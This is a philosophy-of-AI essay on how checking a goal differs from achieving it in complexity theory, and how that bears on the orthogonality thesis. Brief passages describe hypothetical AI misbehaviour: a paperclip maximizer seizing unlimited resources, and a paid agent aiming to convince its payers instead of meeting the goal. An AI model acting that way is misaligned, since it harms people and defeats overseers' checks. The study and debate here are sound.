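# Goals That Are Hard to Check and Goals That Are Hard to Achieve

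## Scoring an outcome, evaluating a policy and finding a good one

Computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. It gives a precise way to separate two difficulties a goal can have. A goal may be hard to check, so that even someone with a full record of what happened needs an enormous computation to tell whether the result meets it. Or it may be easy to check but hard to achieve. For example, anyone can check a completed Sudoku grid in a minute or two, but filling it in may take an afternoon.

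This difference bears on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) proposed in *The Superintelligent Will*. He described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so that in principle an agent could have more or less any final goal, however dull or brilliant it was. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. The thesis concerns logical possibility, and it does not imply that it would be easy to build a highly intelligent agent with a chosen goal.

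Bostrom attached some caveats, and two of them already concern computation. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold complex motivations. An agent also "has" a goal only if the goal is connected to the way it makes decisions, which takes processing power. (His remaining caveat is about agents that can modify themselves: one with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.)

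Part of his case for the thesis is that intelligent search for good plans can serve any goal. Search takes more computation for some goals than for others, so some defenders of the thesis add a tractability clause, the proviso that an agent pursuing a goal faces no difficulty beyond the computational difficulty of the goal itself. Computational difficulty can mean at least four things here.

### Four questions about one delivery van

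Suppose a driver has to deliver parcels to 20 addresses and be back at the depot by five o'clock. Traffic is random, but the dispatcher has records of how often each road jams.

In the evening the dispatcher can check the van's log to see whether the driver met the goal. This is *outcome scoring*, which means computing how well a goal was met, given a full description of what happened. Here it takes one pass through the log to tick off 20 addresses and read one clock time.

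In the morning, before there is a log, the dispatcher has only a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation, such as taking the addresses in a set order and using the ring road if the bridge is jammed. *Policy evaluation* means computing how well the rule can be expected to do, which here is the chance of being back by five. If 40 stretches of road matter and each may be clear or jammed, there are 2^40 traffic patterns, about a trillion, and the exact answer is the total probability of the patterns in which the van is on time. If the jams are independent and delays come in whole minutes, the dispatcher can avoid listing the patterns by working out the chance of each possible arrival time at one stop from the chances at the stop before. Jams that depend on one another, through rain or a football match, can make this method fail. The dispatcher might then simulate 10,000 random days,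 which gives the chance to within about one percentage point. That is accurate enough for most businesses, but not to tell whether a chance very close to 90% is just above or just below it.

*Optimization* is finding a policy that scores well, or the best one. Twenty addresses can be visited in about 2.4 quintillion orders, and those are only the rules that ignore traffic. A rule based on ten reports of "clear" or "jammed" has to cover 1,024 situations, and if it picks one of two roads in each, there are 2^1,024 such rules. Complexity theory mostly studies yes-or-no problems, so researchers usually replace optimization with *policy existence*, the question of whether any policy scores above a given threshold. Little is lost, because someone who could answer that question could try a threshold of 50%, then 75% or 25% depending on the answer, and keep halving the range to close in on the best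 achievable score.

The last task is *certifying optimality*, which means showing that no other policy would score higher than the best one found. This can be much harder than finding the policy, even without any traffic. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives an example. On 18 March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units, which anyone with the map data could check by adding up the distances. By June researchers had established that no trip could be shorter than 855,528 units, so a better one would save at most 69 units, less than a hundredth of one percent. They didn't raise that lower bound to the length of Helsgaun's route, and so prove it optimal, until 20 May 2004, fourteen months after he found it. The whole computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on a single machine.

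Which of these questions is hard depends on how the goal is worded. "Be back by five" is easy to score. "Take the shortest route" describes nearly the same errand, but nobody can score it from the log alone, because scoring it also requires showing that no shorter route exists. A goal can also be easy to achieve but hard to check. A two-line loop achieves the goal "write a program that never stops", but no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it will stop, so no scorer can handle every possible attempt.

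### A model of acting under chance

Planning researchers put problems like the van's into a standard form. A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that sees the current state and chooses actions whose results depend partly on chance. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent gets only observations, which may not reveal the whole state. A driver's problem is an MDP if a live map shows every jam in the city, and a POMDP if the driver sees only the road ahead.

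Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, define both by a list of seven items, M = (S, s₀, A, O, t, o, r):

- S, A and O are the finite sets of states, actions and observations, and s₀ is the state at the start;
- t(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′;
- o(s) is the observation the agent receives in state s;
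- r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.

In an MDP the observation simply is the state. At the other extreme every state gives the same observation, and the agent acts blind.

Policies differ in the information they can use. A stationary policy uses only the current observation, a time-dependent policy also uses the step number, and a history-dependent policy can use every observation so far. Memory helps when the state is partly hidden. For example, a driver who passed an accident an hour ago should still avoid that road.

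To judge a policy one also has to fix a *horizon*, the number of steps over which its rewards count. For a finite horizon the expected reward is

performance = sum over all steps k and states s of [probability of being in s after k steps] × [reward for the action the policy picks in s].

The probability in the formula is the sum, over every path of k steps from s₀ to s, of the product of the path's transition probabilities. With an infinite horizon, the total expected reward may grow without limit, so it is usual either to multiply the reward at step k by β^k, with β between 0 and 1, or to take the long-run average reward per step. The formula also covers deadlines. If the only reward is one point for being back on time, the expected reward is the probability of being back on time.

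*The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk, 2013) gives the example of making a sand castle with two actions, digging and building. Digging produces a moat with probability 1/2. Building without a moat succeeds with probability 1/4. Building behind a moat succeeds with probability 1/2, but with probability 1/4 the moat collapses, and otherwise nothing changes. Under the policy "dig, dig, build", there is a moat after two digs with probability 3/4, so the policy succeeds with probability 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375. A policy that digs until a moat appears, at most three times, and then builds succeeds with probability 0.46875.

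Those two figures are policy evaluations, and neither policy is the best one for three actions. We can find the best policy by working backwards. With one action left, building succeeds with probability 1/2 behind a moat and 1/4 without. With two left, building both times is best, and succeeds with probability 11/16 behind a moat and 7/16 without. With three left and no moat, building at once gives 1/4 + 3/4 × 7/16 = 37/64, while digging first gives the average of 11/16 and 7/16, which is 36/64. So the best policy is to build three times and never dig, by a margin of 1/64. The calculation also proves that this policy is optimal, because at every stage it compares the alternatives in each state that matters.

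It works because the domain has only four states. A *flat* description of a domain lists every state, with a table of transition probabilities for each action. A *succinct* description represents the states with variables and the transitions with something compact, such as a circuit of logic gates that takes the states before and after and outputs a probability. The sand castle needs two yes-or-no variables. The van needs 60, one for whether each of 20 parcels has been delivered and one for whether each of 40 roads is jammed. That makes about 10^18 states, even without including the time of day. Complexity theory measures the computation a problem needs relative to the length of its description. A method that visits each state once is therefore fast on flat descriptions but far too slow on many succinct ones, so claims that planning is "easy" or "hard" mean little unless we know which kind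 of description they are about.

### What the complexity classes ask

Complexity theorists distinguish between polynomial and exponential growth in running time. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, contrasts running times such as n or n², where n is the size of the input, with 2^n or n!. At n = 60, n² is 3,600 and 2^n is about a quintillion. Theorists call an algorithm efficient if some polynomial bounds its running time. Aaronson grants that this distinction can mislead, since 1.00000001^n steps would be far quicker in practice than n^10,000. He defends it because polynomial algorithms have so often proved usable in practice and exponential ones unusable.

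A complexity class is the set of yes-or-no problems that a given kind of computation can solve. These are the classes that matter for planning, each with a question about the van. The questions assume that the traffic is given as a succinct description.

| Class | What puts a problem in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | A program can answer it in polynomial time | Does this log show 20 deliveries and a return by five? |
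| NP | Every yes has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time | With fixed distances, is there a round trip of at most 100 km? |
| co-NP | Every no has such a proof | Is every round trip longer than 100 km? |
| PP | The answer is yes exactly when most random runs of a fast program accept | Is this route on time in more than half of all equally likely traffic patterns? |
| NP^PP | Guess a candidate, then check it with a PP computation | Is there a route that is on time in more than half of them? |
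| PSPACE | A program can answer it in polynomial memory, however long it runs | Can a driver who reacts to every jam, over a limited number of steps, have a 90% chance? |
| EXP | A program can answer it in exponential time | The same question with no limit on the number of steps |

NP contains every problem in P, because a program that can find the answer unaided needs no proof. Aaronson warns against misreading NP as "non-polynomial". The difference between NP and co-NP held up the Swedish team. A round trip of 855,597 units proves by itself that a trip of that length exists. The claim that no trip of 855,596 units exists is about all the other trips, and nobody knows a form of short proof that works for every claim of this kind.

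Although PP resembles an opinion poll, sampling can't settle near-ties. If the van is on time in exactly half of the traffic patterns plus one, a sample of any practical size will miss the difference. PP is in fact at least as powerful as NP. To find out whether any trip under 100 km exists, a program can toss a coin. On heads it accepts; on tails it picks a candidate trip at random and accepts only if the trip is under 100 km. It accepts in more than half of its runs exactly when at least one such trip exists. Deciding an exact majority can therefore be as hard as searching, which is why evaluating one given policy may already be as hard as any problem in NP.

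Undecidable problems lie outside all these classes, because no algorithm answers them correctly on every input, however long it runs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) recounts how Gödel, Turing and Church disproved in the 1930s the mathematician David Hilbert's belief that every mathematical problem was solvable. Limiting length can make an undecidable problem decidable but very slow to solve. For example, no algorithm can tell, for every statement in a standard formal system, whether it has a proof. Aaronson points out that a computer could decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols by trying all 2^n strings, though for n = 1,000 the universe would run down before the search finished.

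Goldsmith and colleagues give the order of the classes, with ⊆ for "is contained in":

P ⊆ NP and co-NP ⊆ PP ⊆ NP^PP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP.

NP^PP fits inside PSPACE because a program can go through every guess and every sequence of coin tosses one at a time, keeping a tally and reusing the same memory. PSPACE fits inside EXP because a polynomial amount of memory has only exponentially many configurations, and a program that repeats one will loop forever, so any program that halts must do so within exponential time.

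Almost none of these containments is known to be strict. Theorists have proved that P differs from EXP, so at least one containment between them must be strict, but nobody knows which. Nearly every complexity theorist assumes that P differs from NP, though this is unproved. If it is true, P also differs from PSPACE, because PSPACE contains NP. Lusena and colleagues therefore describe PSPACE-hard problems as "apparently" intractable and EXP-hard problems as "certainly" intractable.

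Results announced in the autumn of 2026 did not change this. OpenAI and Anthropic both claimed algorithms that refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a central NP problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time in the worst case. 3-SAT asks for a setting of on-off switches that satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* notes that the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is below exponential but above polynomial, and that no one had independently validated the proof when the company announced it. In November Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP about the size of the circuits needed to compute certain polynomials. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), rated it the field's most important result of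 the year so far. The proof-checking software Lean has verified the proof, but NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that, according to Anthropic's own documentation, no human mathematician had done so. Even if both results stand, P versus NP stays open. In December Fortnow told readers of Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) not to expect AI to settle it soon.

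### Hard for a family of cases

Researchers place a problem within a class by *reduction*, a fast translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. For example, suppose we want to know whether a round trip can visit each of n towns exactly once using only the roads on a map. We can set the distance between two towns to 1 if a direct road connects them and 2 if not. A round trip through all the towns with total length n then exists exactly when the trip on the map does. Any fast method for finding short round trips would therefore also solve the road-map problem quickly.

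A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Tens of thousands of problems are NP-complete, including finding short round trips and finding a group of people in a social network who are all friends with one another, if the group size is part of the input rather than fixed at, say, 300. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of these problems would give polynomial-time algorithms for all of them.

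Such a result establishes worst-case hardness for a family of instances that grows without limit, and it cannot apply to a single instance. Whether 855,597 is the shortest length for those 24,978 places in Sweden has one fixed answer, so a program that just prints "yes" gives it instantly. The hard part was finding out whether "yes" was correct, which the team managed even though the general problem is NP-complete. Similarly, the goal "Deliver these parcels today" has no complexity class until somebody specifies what can vary and grow, such as the number of addresses, the number of roads or the length of the working day, and different choices can give different classes.

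A worst-case hardness result also doesn't show how common the hard instances are. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), wrote that, apart from code-breaking, we are running out of examples of real-world problems that still need P = NP. He also predicted that the new 3-SAT algorithms will never beat existing solvers, which take exponential time in the worst case but handle many practical inputs well. Lusena and colleagues make the same point about their own theorems on POMDPs. Unless certain complexity classes coincide, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a close-to-optimal policy for every POMDP, but existing algorithms are both fast and close to optimal on many of them.

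## The view that an agent is as tractable as its goal

The words "more or less" in Bostrom's thesis allow for what he calls "weak constraints". Those involving memory and processing power limit which goals a mind can hold, so they matter most for simple minds, but they don't limit how hard a goal may be to achieve. One of his examples is an AI that calculates decimal places of pi indefinitely, a task that no agent will ever finish.

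More capable minds may also need a lot of resources to hold some goals. Bostrom thinks an agent has a reason to delete part of its goal if that part takes a lot of storage or processing and is unlikely ever to affect a decision. He also describes a goal that could take far more resources to check than to achieve. An agent that wants to make 32 paperclips can soon make them, but it can't be completely certain that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. If it has nothing better to do, it may go on testing them forever and acquire more resources for further tests. Bostrom presents this as a reason why agents with modest goals might still want unlimited resources, and doesn't suggest that an agent couldn't have the goal.

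### Goals too slow to check

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong defends a narrower thesis because he considers Bostrom's version false if taken literally. He excludes all goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as Bostrom's example of wanting to be stupid. He adds that it is hard to see how an agent with that goal could have become intelligent.

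He also excludes goals so complex that they cripple the agent. His examples are a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe and one that takes the agent twenty years "each time it checks what its goal is". His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal has "feasible complexity" and doesn't refer to the agent's intelligence. "Complexity" here means the length of the goal's description and the time it takes to consult, not the time it takes to find a way of achieving the goal.

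This exclusion therefore concerns how hard a goal is to check. An agent that compares plans has to check each plan's predicted result against its goal. If each check takes twenty years, comparing 1,000 plans takes 20,000 years, even if every plan would be easy to carry out.

In Armstrong's 2012 draft, *General purpose intelligence*, the delay was only five years, and it occurred each time the agent "checks its goal". This wording could also cover checking whether the goal has been met, which matters for a goal such as "take the shortest route". An agent can recall those four words instantly, so the published wording doesn't exclude the goal, but checking whether a particular route meets it may take years.

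Neither version excludes goals for being hard to achieve. In a footnote, Armstrong even allows impossible goals, such as disproving modus ponens (the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P then Q") within classical logic. He expects an intelligent agent to realize quickly that this means proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do. The goal is easy to check, because a program could verify any proposed proof line by line, but it is impossible to achieve if classical logic is consistent.

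### What a denier has to assert

Armstrong's argument for the restricted thesis starts with an agent that has unlimited computing power. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximizes whatever reward signal it receives. No computer can run AIXI, but there are computable approximations that need enormous resources. If someone can measure how far a goal has been met, they can use that measurement as a reward signal, and an agent like AIXI will then pursue the goal. Armstrong imagines giving such a super-agent a goal G and the task of designing an agent that would pursue G in our world. If the super-agent would succeed, then an efficient real-world agent with goal G is possible, even though the super-agent isn't.

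In the draft, Armstrong wrote that AIXI works for any utility function, meaning any rule that assigns scores to outcomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another defender of the orthogonality thesis, objected in the comments that AIXI can maximize only a signal that reaches its senses, not a score for the state of the world. Armstrong thanked him for the correction. The published argument covers only "measurable" goals, so it also assumes that somebody can check the goal.

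Armstrong then lists what people who deny the thesis have to assert. They must hold that for some goal G:

1. no efficient real-world algorithm with goal G can exist;
2. a being with goal G and as much intelligence, time and resources as it likes would fail to design one;
3. a highly motivated human society would fail to design one, even with a million years and huge resources;
4. a highly motivated human society with large resources could not achieve G itself;
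5. no alien society could achieve G either;
6. no pattern of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, would produce a highly efficient agent that pursues G;
7. no evolutionary or environmental pressures would produce one.

He thinks the later claims follow from the first, and that all of them are extraordinarily strong. The fourth in particular seems to him to "run counter to everything we know about human nature".

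This list is about achieving goals. Armstrong uses "efficient" to mean "intelligent", and his test of intelligence is whether an agent can effectively achieve its goals in general situations. The fourth and fifth claims are just that G cannot be achieved. But his exclusions removed only goals that take too many resources to describe or consult, so some of the remaining goals cannot be achieved. If classical logic is consistent, no human or alien society could disprove modus ponens, however motivated it was. The fourth and fifth claims are true of that goal, and neither is extraordinary. The same goes for a goal that is possible in principle but would take longer than the age of the universe to work out.

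Armstrong could reply that an agent may be highly intelligent and still fail at one impossible goal, because it succeeds at nearly everything else it tries. His footnote suggests this view. But then the fact that nobody can achieve G isn't evidence against the thesis, so the fourth and fifth claims don't belong on a list of embarrassing things that deniers must say. The list is most persuasive for goals that people could achieve if they cared enough, such as covering a desert with solar panels. It would be strange if nobody could design an efficient agent with such a goal.

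### Agents built around a checker

Armstrong also describes ways of constructing agents with unusual goals, several of which require the goal to be easy to check. In one design, a single program contains a threatened agent and a "gun wielder". The gun wielder measures progress towards the goal, and punishes or erases the agent if there isn't any. It needn't be very intelligent, because it only has to check whether its goal is being met. The threatened agent wants to survive, so it uses its intelligence to pursue that goal. In the draft, Armstrong claims that combining algorithms can produce an AI with "any easily checkable goal". In the paper, he changed this to "any easily measurable goal".

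This works well for goals that are easy to check and hard to achieve, but badly for "take the shortest route", which is also hard to check. When Helsgaun found his trip through Sweden, a gun wielder with that goal couldn't have known whether to spare him until the proof that it was the shortest came fourteen months later.

Another design connects a human-level AI with goal G to an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that answers questions accurately. The human-level AI asks what would happen if it took various actions, and chooses the one that best serves G. This makes policy evaluation easy, but the human-level AI still has to decide which actions to ask about. An Oracle could tell the van's dispatcher the exact chance of being back by five under any rule, but there would be far too many rules to ask about one by one. A sensible dispatcher would instead ask whether any rule gives a chance above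 90%. The Oracle would then answer the policy existence question and do most of the search.

### The weak and strong forms

Unlike Armstrong, Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article he wrote for the explanatory website Arbital, makes the difficulty of achieving a goal part of the thesis itself. He distinguishes two forms:

- The *weak form* is that since making paperclips is a tractable goal, an agent that optimizes it exists somewhere in the space of possible designs.
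- The *strong form* is that this agent needn't be twisted, complicated or inefficient. There is no extra difficulty in the existence of an agent that pursues a goal, beyond the computational tractability of the goal.

The last sentence contains the tractability clause. Yudkowsky's short version of it is "Goal-directed agents are as tractable as their goals."

Both forms are about which designs exist, and neither requires that every design can take every goal. For example, AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, cares only about its sensory data and would be hard to adapt to want large diamonds in the outside world. The thesis also doesn't require a single agent that can switch between arbitrary goals while running, which *Orthogonality is expensive* treats as a separate property. Yudkowsky first said that there was no extra difficulty in "creating" an agent with a given goal, and later reworded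 the claim to be about the agent's "existence". Under the new wording, a goal that is hard to train into an AI is not a counterexample.

Unachievable goals show how Yudkowsky's position differs from Armstrong's. Yudkowsky points out that even if aliens offered us great wealth, we couldn't make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, or work out how to make a cryptographic hash of the universe come out as zero. Armstrong would say that an agent can still have such a goal. The weak form doesn't cover these goals, because it assumes the goal is tractable. The strong form implies only that an agent with such a goal will find it no harder to achieve than anyone else would. One reader, commenting on Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, objected that the argument from tractable search seemed to be about accomplishing goals rather than holding them.

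### Aliens who pay for paperclips

To support the strong form, Yudkowsky imagines aliens who credibly offer us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. His argument goes like this:

1. We would have no special intellectual difficulty in making lots of paperclips. We could estimate how many a given policy would yield, and look for policies that yield many. We would also remember to eat, and we'd do scientific research if it led to more paperclips later.
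2. These are questions of fact. How many paperclips a factory will produce doesn't depend on why anyone wants to know.
3. So another agent could do the same calculations and act on the results without being paid, because it wants paperclips for their own sake.
4. The same reasoning applies to other goals. Let U be a function that scores outcomes. However good you, or a superintelligent version of you, would be at getting a high U-score for pay, an agent that wants a high U-score for its own sake can be at least that good.

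A critic has to attack the third step. It would fail if wanting paperclips for their own sake required an agent to be unable to notice how pointless they are. This defect might limit the agent's intelligence, and a superintelligence without the defect that was paid to make paperclips could then make more of them than the agent could.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend this step in "Orthogonality", part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, using tiny titanium cubes in place of paperclips. They argue that for every mind that could make the cubes efficiently for pay, there is another possible mind with those calculations "hooked right into the action system". Someone who has to sell cubes to feed a family won't stop just because cubes are boring. Neither will an agent that takes whatever action leads to the most cubes, since its calculations about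 what is boring don't affect what it does.

A second defence is that intelligent agents already pursue means to ends. In Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, Yudkowsky describes a paperclip maximizer that needs matter, so it explores space. To do that it builds probes, which require titanium, and to gather the titanium it lays rails for a cart. At each level it has to avoid spoiling the levels above. Most of the thinking goes into the probes and factories, so it should make little difference whether the chain ends with paperclips or with something else the agent gets in exchange for them. He concedes that checking plans may take more work for some goals. An agent that wanted a flourishing future might have to make sure that none of its own computations were sentient, which he supposes could take 5% more computation. This wouldn't refute the strong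 form, because an agent that pursued the same future for pay would have to make the same checks.

In the comments on the Arbital article, Yudkowsky suggested that orthogonality is true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equivalent resources. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had assumed a stricter standard, that the maximizer's relative efficiency approaches 100% as systems become more sophisticated. Complexity classes are too coarse to determine which standard an agent meets, because a program that takes 5% longer than another, or a hundred times longer, is in the same class. A hardness theorem can therefore show that both agents face a hard problem without showing that they are equally good at it.

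Besides the thought experiment, Yudkowsky appeals to formal designs. Researchers can write down a formula for an agent that works with any goal, if the agent can be larger than its environment and use unlimited computing power. By early 2017 they had also specified agents that can reason about their own design and keep their goals. The running time of these agents is roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions they consider, which is extremely slow, since 2^(2^n) reaches 2^1,024 when n is 10. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who expects all AIs to end up valuing sapient life must claim that such designs can be made efficient for finding policies that protect sapient life, but never for finding policies that make paperclips. The designs are good evidence that goals and reasoning can be separate in principle, but, as Christiano objected, they aren't evidence about efficiency.

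### One word for two questions

Yudkowsky asks how many paperclips would result from a policy π0, and how we can find a policy π that would result in many. The first question is policy evaluation and the second is optimization. He says neither would be especially burdensome or intractable, and he uses "tractable" for both.

Treating checking and achieving as one question does no harm with paperclips, because a factory manager can both estimate a plan's output and think of better plans. Other goals are easy in only one of these ways. With independent jams, the dispatcher can evaluate any one order of stops quickly, but finding the best order is hard. A two-line loop achieves the goal "write a program that never stops", but checking whether an arbitrary program achieves it is hard. So whether such a goal counts as tractable depends on whether we mean easy to check or easy to achieve.

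Yudkowsky mentions only the search for policies with high U-scores in his general statement of the strong form. A search that tries out candidates has to evaluate them, so it usually involves the first question too, though the two-line loop shows that it doesn't have to. He also asks only for a high score, so the agent doesn't have to certify that its policy is the best.

The comparison between the two agents still works if we separate these questions, since any question that is hard for one is hard for the other. But the weak form becomes ambiguous, because it starts from the premise that a goal is tractable and infers that an agent with that goal exists. For "take the shortest route", this premise may be true if "tractable" means we can find a very good route, and false if it means we can tell whether a route is the shortest.

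Goals that are hard to check also complicate the story about the aliens, who have to know when to pay. They can count paperclips, but if they had offered a fortune for the shortest trip through Sweden, they would have needed a way to tell whether Helsgaun had found it. Without one, they would have had to pay for whatever convinced them, and a paid agent would have had a reason to aim at convincing them instead. An agent that wanted the shortest trip for its own sake would not have had that reason. The test therefore works best when payment depends on the result itself, which we can assume only if the aliens can check it.

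### Why only external actions count

Yudkowsky limits "tractability" to the problem of computing external actions that achieve external goals. The term doesn't cover making sure that the agent keeps pursuing U, or finding out what kind of successor would share that goal.

Suppose an agent that wants paperclips needs ten times as much computation as one that is paid to make them, because it must keep itself from drifting towards other goals. If "tractability" included this work, a defender could say that the goal itself takes ten times as much computation, so the agent is still as tractable as its goal. No discovery could then refute the thesis. Under Yudkowsky's restriction, the extra work counts against the thesis, because finding ways to make paperclips is no harder than before but the agent is worse at it. He wants orthogonality to be true in practice, rather than because "optimization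 problem" has been conveniently defined.

He makes one exception, for goals that specify how the agent must think, such as "Make paperclips for some terminal reason other than valuing paperclips", so the strong form covers only goals about results. It would still be false if some such goals were easy to pursue for pay but hard for a powerful agent to keep. Yudkowsky says Christiano gives this significant probability.

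## The view that computational limits narrow the range of goals

Yudkowsky appeals to formal designs that require enormous or unlimited computing power. Real agents have to limit how much computation they use, and several critics argue that this favours some goals over others. Few of them deny that a paperclip maximizer is possible, but they doubt that it would work as well as its rivals, or that one is ever likely to exist.

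### Possible goals and likely goals

An intelligent agent that wants only paperclips might be possible but very unlikely, like a fair bridge deal that gives a particular player all thirteen spades, which has a chance of about one in 635 billion. The weak form of the orthogonality thesis requires only that one such agent be possible, so evidence that these agents are rare doesn't affect it. The strong form is easier to refute, because any extra difficulty that came from having the goal would contradict it. Neither form is a claim about how common a goal will be, which also depends on what people build and which systems survive.

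Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, complained that the thesis is "true-but-useless" when people defend it and "useful-but-implausible" when they apply it. His test case was an agent with circular preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Such an agent would pay a penny for each swap and end up where it started, three pennies poorer. Defenders told him that circular preferences don't count as goals. He replied that a better understanding of intelligence would probably rule out other goals too. The thesis is probably false if "goal" means whatever we can't yet rule out, and a tautology if it means whatever powerful agents can want.

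Yudkowsky answered that everything he infers from orthogonality still follows if we consider only agents without circular preferences, since both friendly agents and paperclip maximizers would remain possible. This is a good reply about which agents are possible, but people often use the thesis to predict what AI systems will be like. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that defenders of the thesis claim only theoretical possibility when criticized but otherwise write as if intelligence and motivation were almost unrelated, and that this exaggerates the chance of hostile AI.

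### The price of a replaceable goal

Beren Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* starts from a design that keeps an agent's goal entirely separate from the rest of its thinking. A world model predicts what each action would lead to, a reward function scores the predictions, and a planner looks for the action with the best score. Anyone can replace one part without changing the others. If the van's dispatcher worked like this and her company decided to save fuel instead of time, she would change the scoring but keep her traffic records and search method.

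The drawback is that she has to search again every morning, and at every junction if she wants to react to traffic. AI designers therefore often *amortize* planning, which means doing most of the work during training and storing the results. In model-free reinforcement learning, for example, a system learns directly which actions tend to earn reward, without predicting their consequences. Such a system resembles a driver who has learned over the years which way to turn at each junction to be back by five. He decides instantly, but his habits may not help him save fuel. He may not know which roads use the most fuel, because he has never had a reason to notice.

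This argument depends on optimization being hard, because an agent that could find a good policy with little computation wouldn't need to store one. Millidge adds that an agent ready for any goal would have to learn and keep information that it never uses for its present goal. He concludes that full separation of goals from the rest of cognition is one end of a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency, and that we shouldn't expect it by default.

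The best reply to Millidge is that he is discussing an agent that can change goals while it runs. The orthogonality thesis requires only that agents with different goals are possible. For example, one driver can learn habits that save time and another can learn habits that save fuel, and both can decide quickly. After a reader objected that this distinction was in a footnote, Millidge moved it into the main text and wondered whether to call his subject "well factoredness" instead. To refute the strong form of the thesis, he would have to show that agents with some goals are less efficient than equally specialized agents paid to achieve the same things. His argument bears more on what is likely than on what is possible. A system trained for one purpose may be hard to redirect to another, so we can't assume that its skill will transfer to whatever goal it ends up with.

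### Goals that change with understanding

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor (2024) argues that agents' goals tend to change as the agents become more intelligent, though not all towards the same goal. She rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and the "diagonality thesis", the claim that final goals converge to a point as intelligence increases.

One of her arguments starts from the standard theory of rational choice, in which an ideal agent gives a probability to every possible state of the world, revises these probabilities correctly when it learns something, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. These calculations are intractable in a complex world. If the jams on the van's 40 roads depend on one another, a single traffic report might change the probability of every traffic pattern. Less intelligent agents have to take shortcuts, so their beliefs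 and preferences will often be inconsistent. More intelligent agents should come closer to the ideal, partly because others can exploit inconsistent preferences. Some combinations of intelligence and values are therefore awkward.

Policy evaluation and optimization are computationally hard, which limits how consistent an agent's preferences can be. This difficulty doesn't make an agent more likely to value paperclips than staples, or human welfare than either. Taylor accepts that the ideal theory leaves the choice of utility function open, and this is her main reason for rejecting diagonality.

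She has a stronger argument about an agent's *ontology*, its theory of what exists. People state goals in terms of the things they think exist, and learning can change those beliefs. If a paperclip maximizer learns to describe the world in terms of quantum fields, it has to decide which arrangements of those fields are paperclips, and whether to count a loop of wire 100 atoms long that could never hold paper. Taylor thinks that carrying an old goal into a new ontology usually takes unnatural "warping", and she finds the existing proposals for doing it unsatisfying.

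This is a problem of outcome scoring, but faster computers may not help. If the original goal doesn't determine whether the tiny loop counts, there is no right answer to compute. One could choose the translation with the least warping, but Taylor says in the comments that choosing how to measure warping "seems more of a preference than a thing rationality applies to".

A defender can reply that an agent paid per paperclip would have the same trouble with borderline cases, so the trouble comes from the goal, and the tractability clause already allows for it. Taylor largely accepts Yudkowsky's story about the aliens, but she points out that as the paid agent learns more, it will also change its mind about what the aliens would reward. This need not refute the strong form, because neither agent has an advantage over the other. But anyone predicting what a superintelligence would do with a goal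 it acquired earlier must consider both kinds of change.

Taylor also draws on undecidable statements, which are mathematical statements that a system's axioms neither prove nor disprove. Logical induction is a computable but extremely slow algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements by letting programs bet on them while a theorem prover settles the bets. Bets on undecidable statements never settle, so their probabilities can end up at many different values. Reasoning still changes these probabilities, because they have to stay consistent with others, so they differ from goals as the orthogonality thesis treats them, as a part of a mind that reasoning doesn't change. It is also hard to know in advance which statements are undecidable, and no algorithm can identify them all. If one could, we could decide whether any statement has a proof by first checking whether it is undecidable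 and, if it isn't, searching until we found a proof or a disproof.

Taylor connects this with goals by showing that beliefs and values can compensate for each other. An agent that doubles the relative probability of rain and halves the utility of everything that happens when it rains will make the same choices as before. So if beliefs don't divide neatly into a part that changes with reasoning and a part that doesn't, she doubts that values do. The argument is only suggestive, because a designer could still build an agent that stores its goal separately. One commenter also objected that when an unsettled statement matters to a goal, working out which action best achieves the goal is difficult for the same reason, and the tractability clause allows for this difficulty.

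Another reader asked why a limited agent's goals should be tractable, when people often want things they can't achieve. Taylor replied that "computationally tractable" was Yudkowsky's phrase and might be too narrow. She was thinking of cases like animals that don't value mathematical beauty because they can't do mathematics. As the reader noted, that is about understanding a goal rather than finding a way to achieve it.

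### Agents that lose the race

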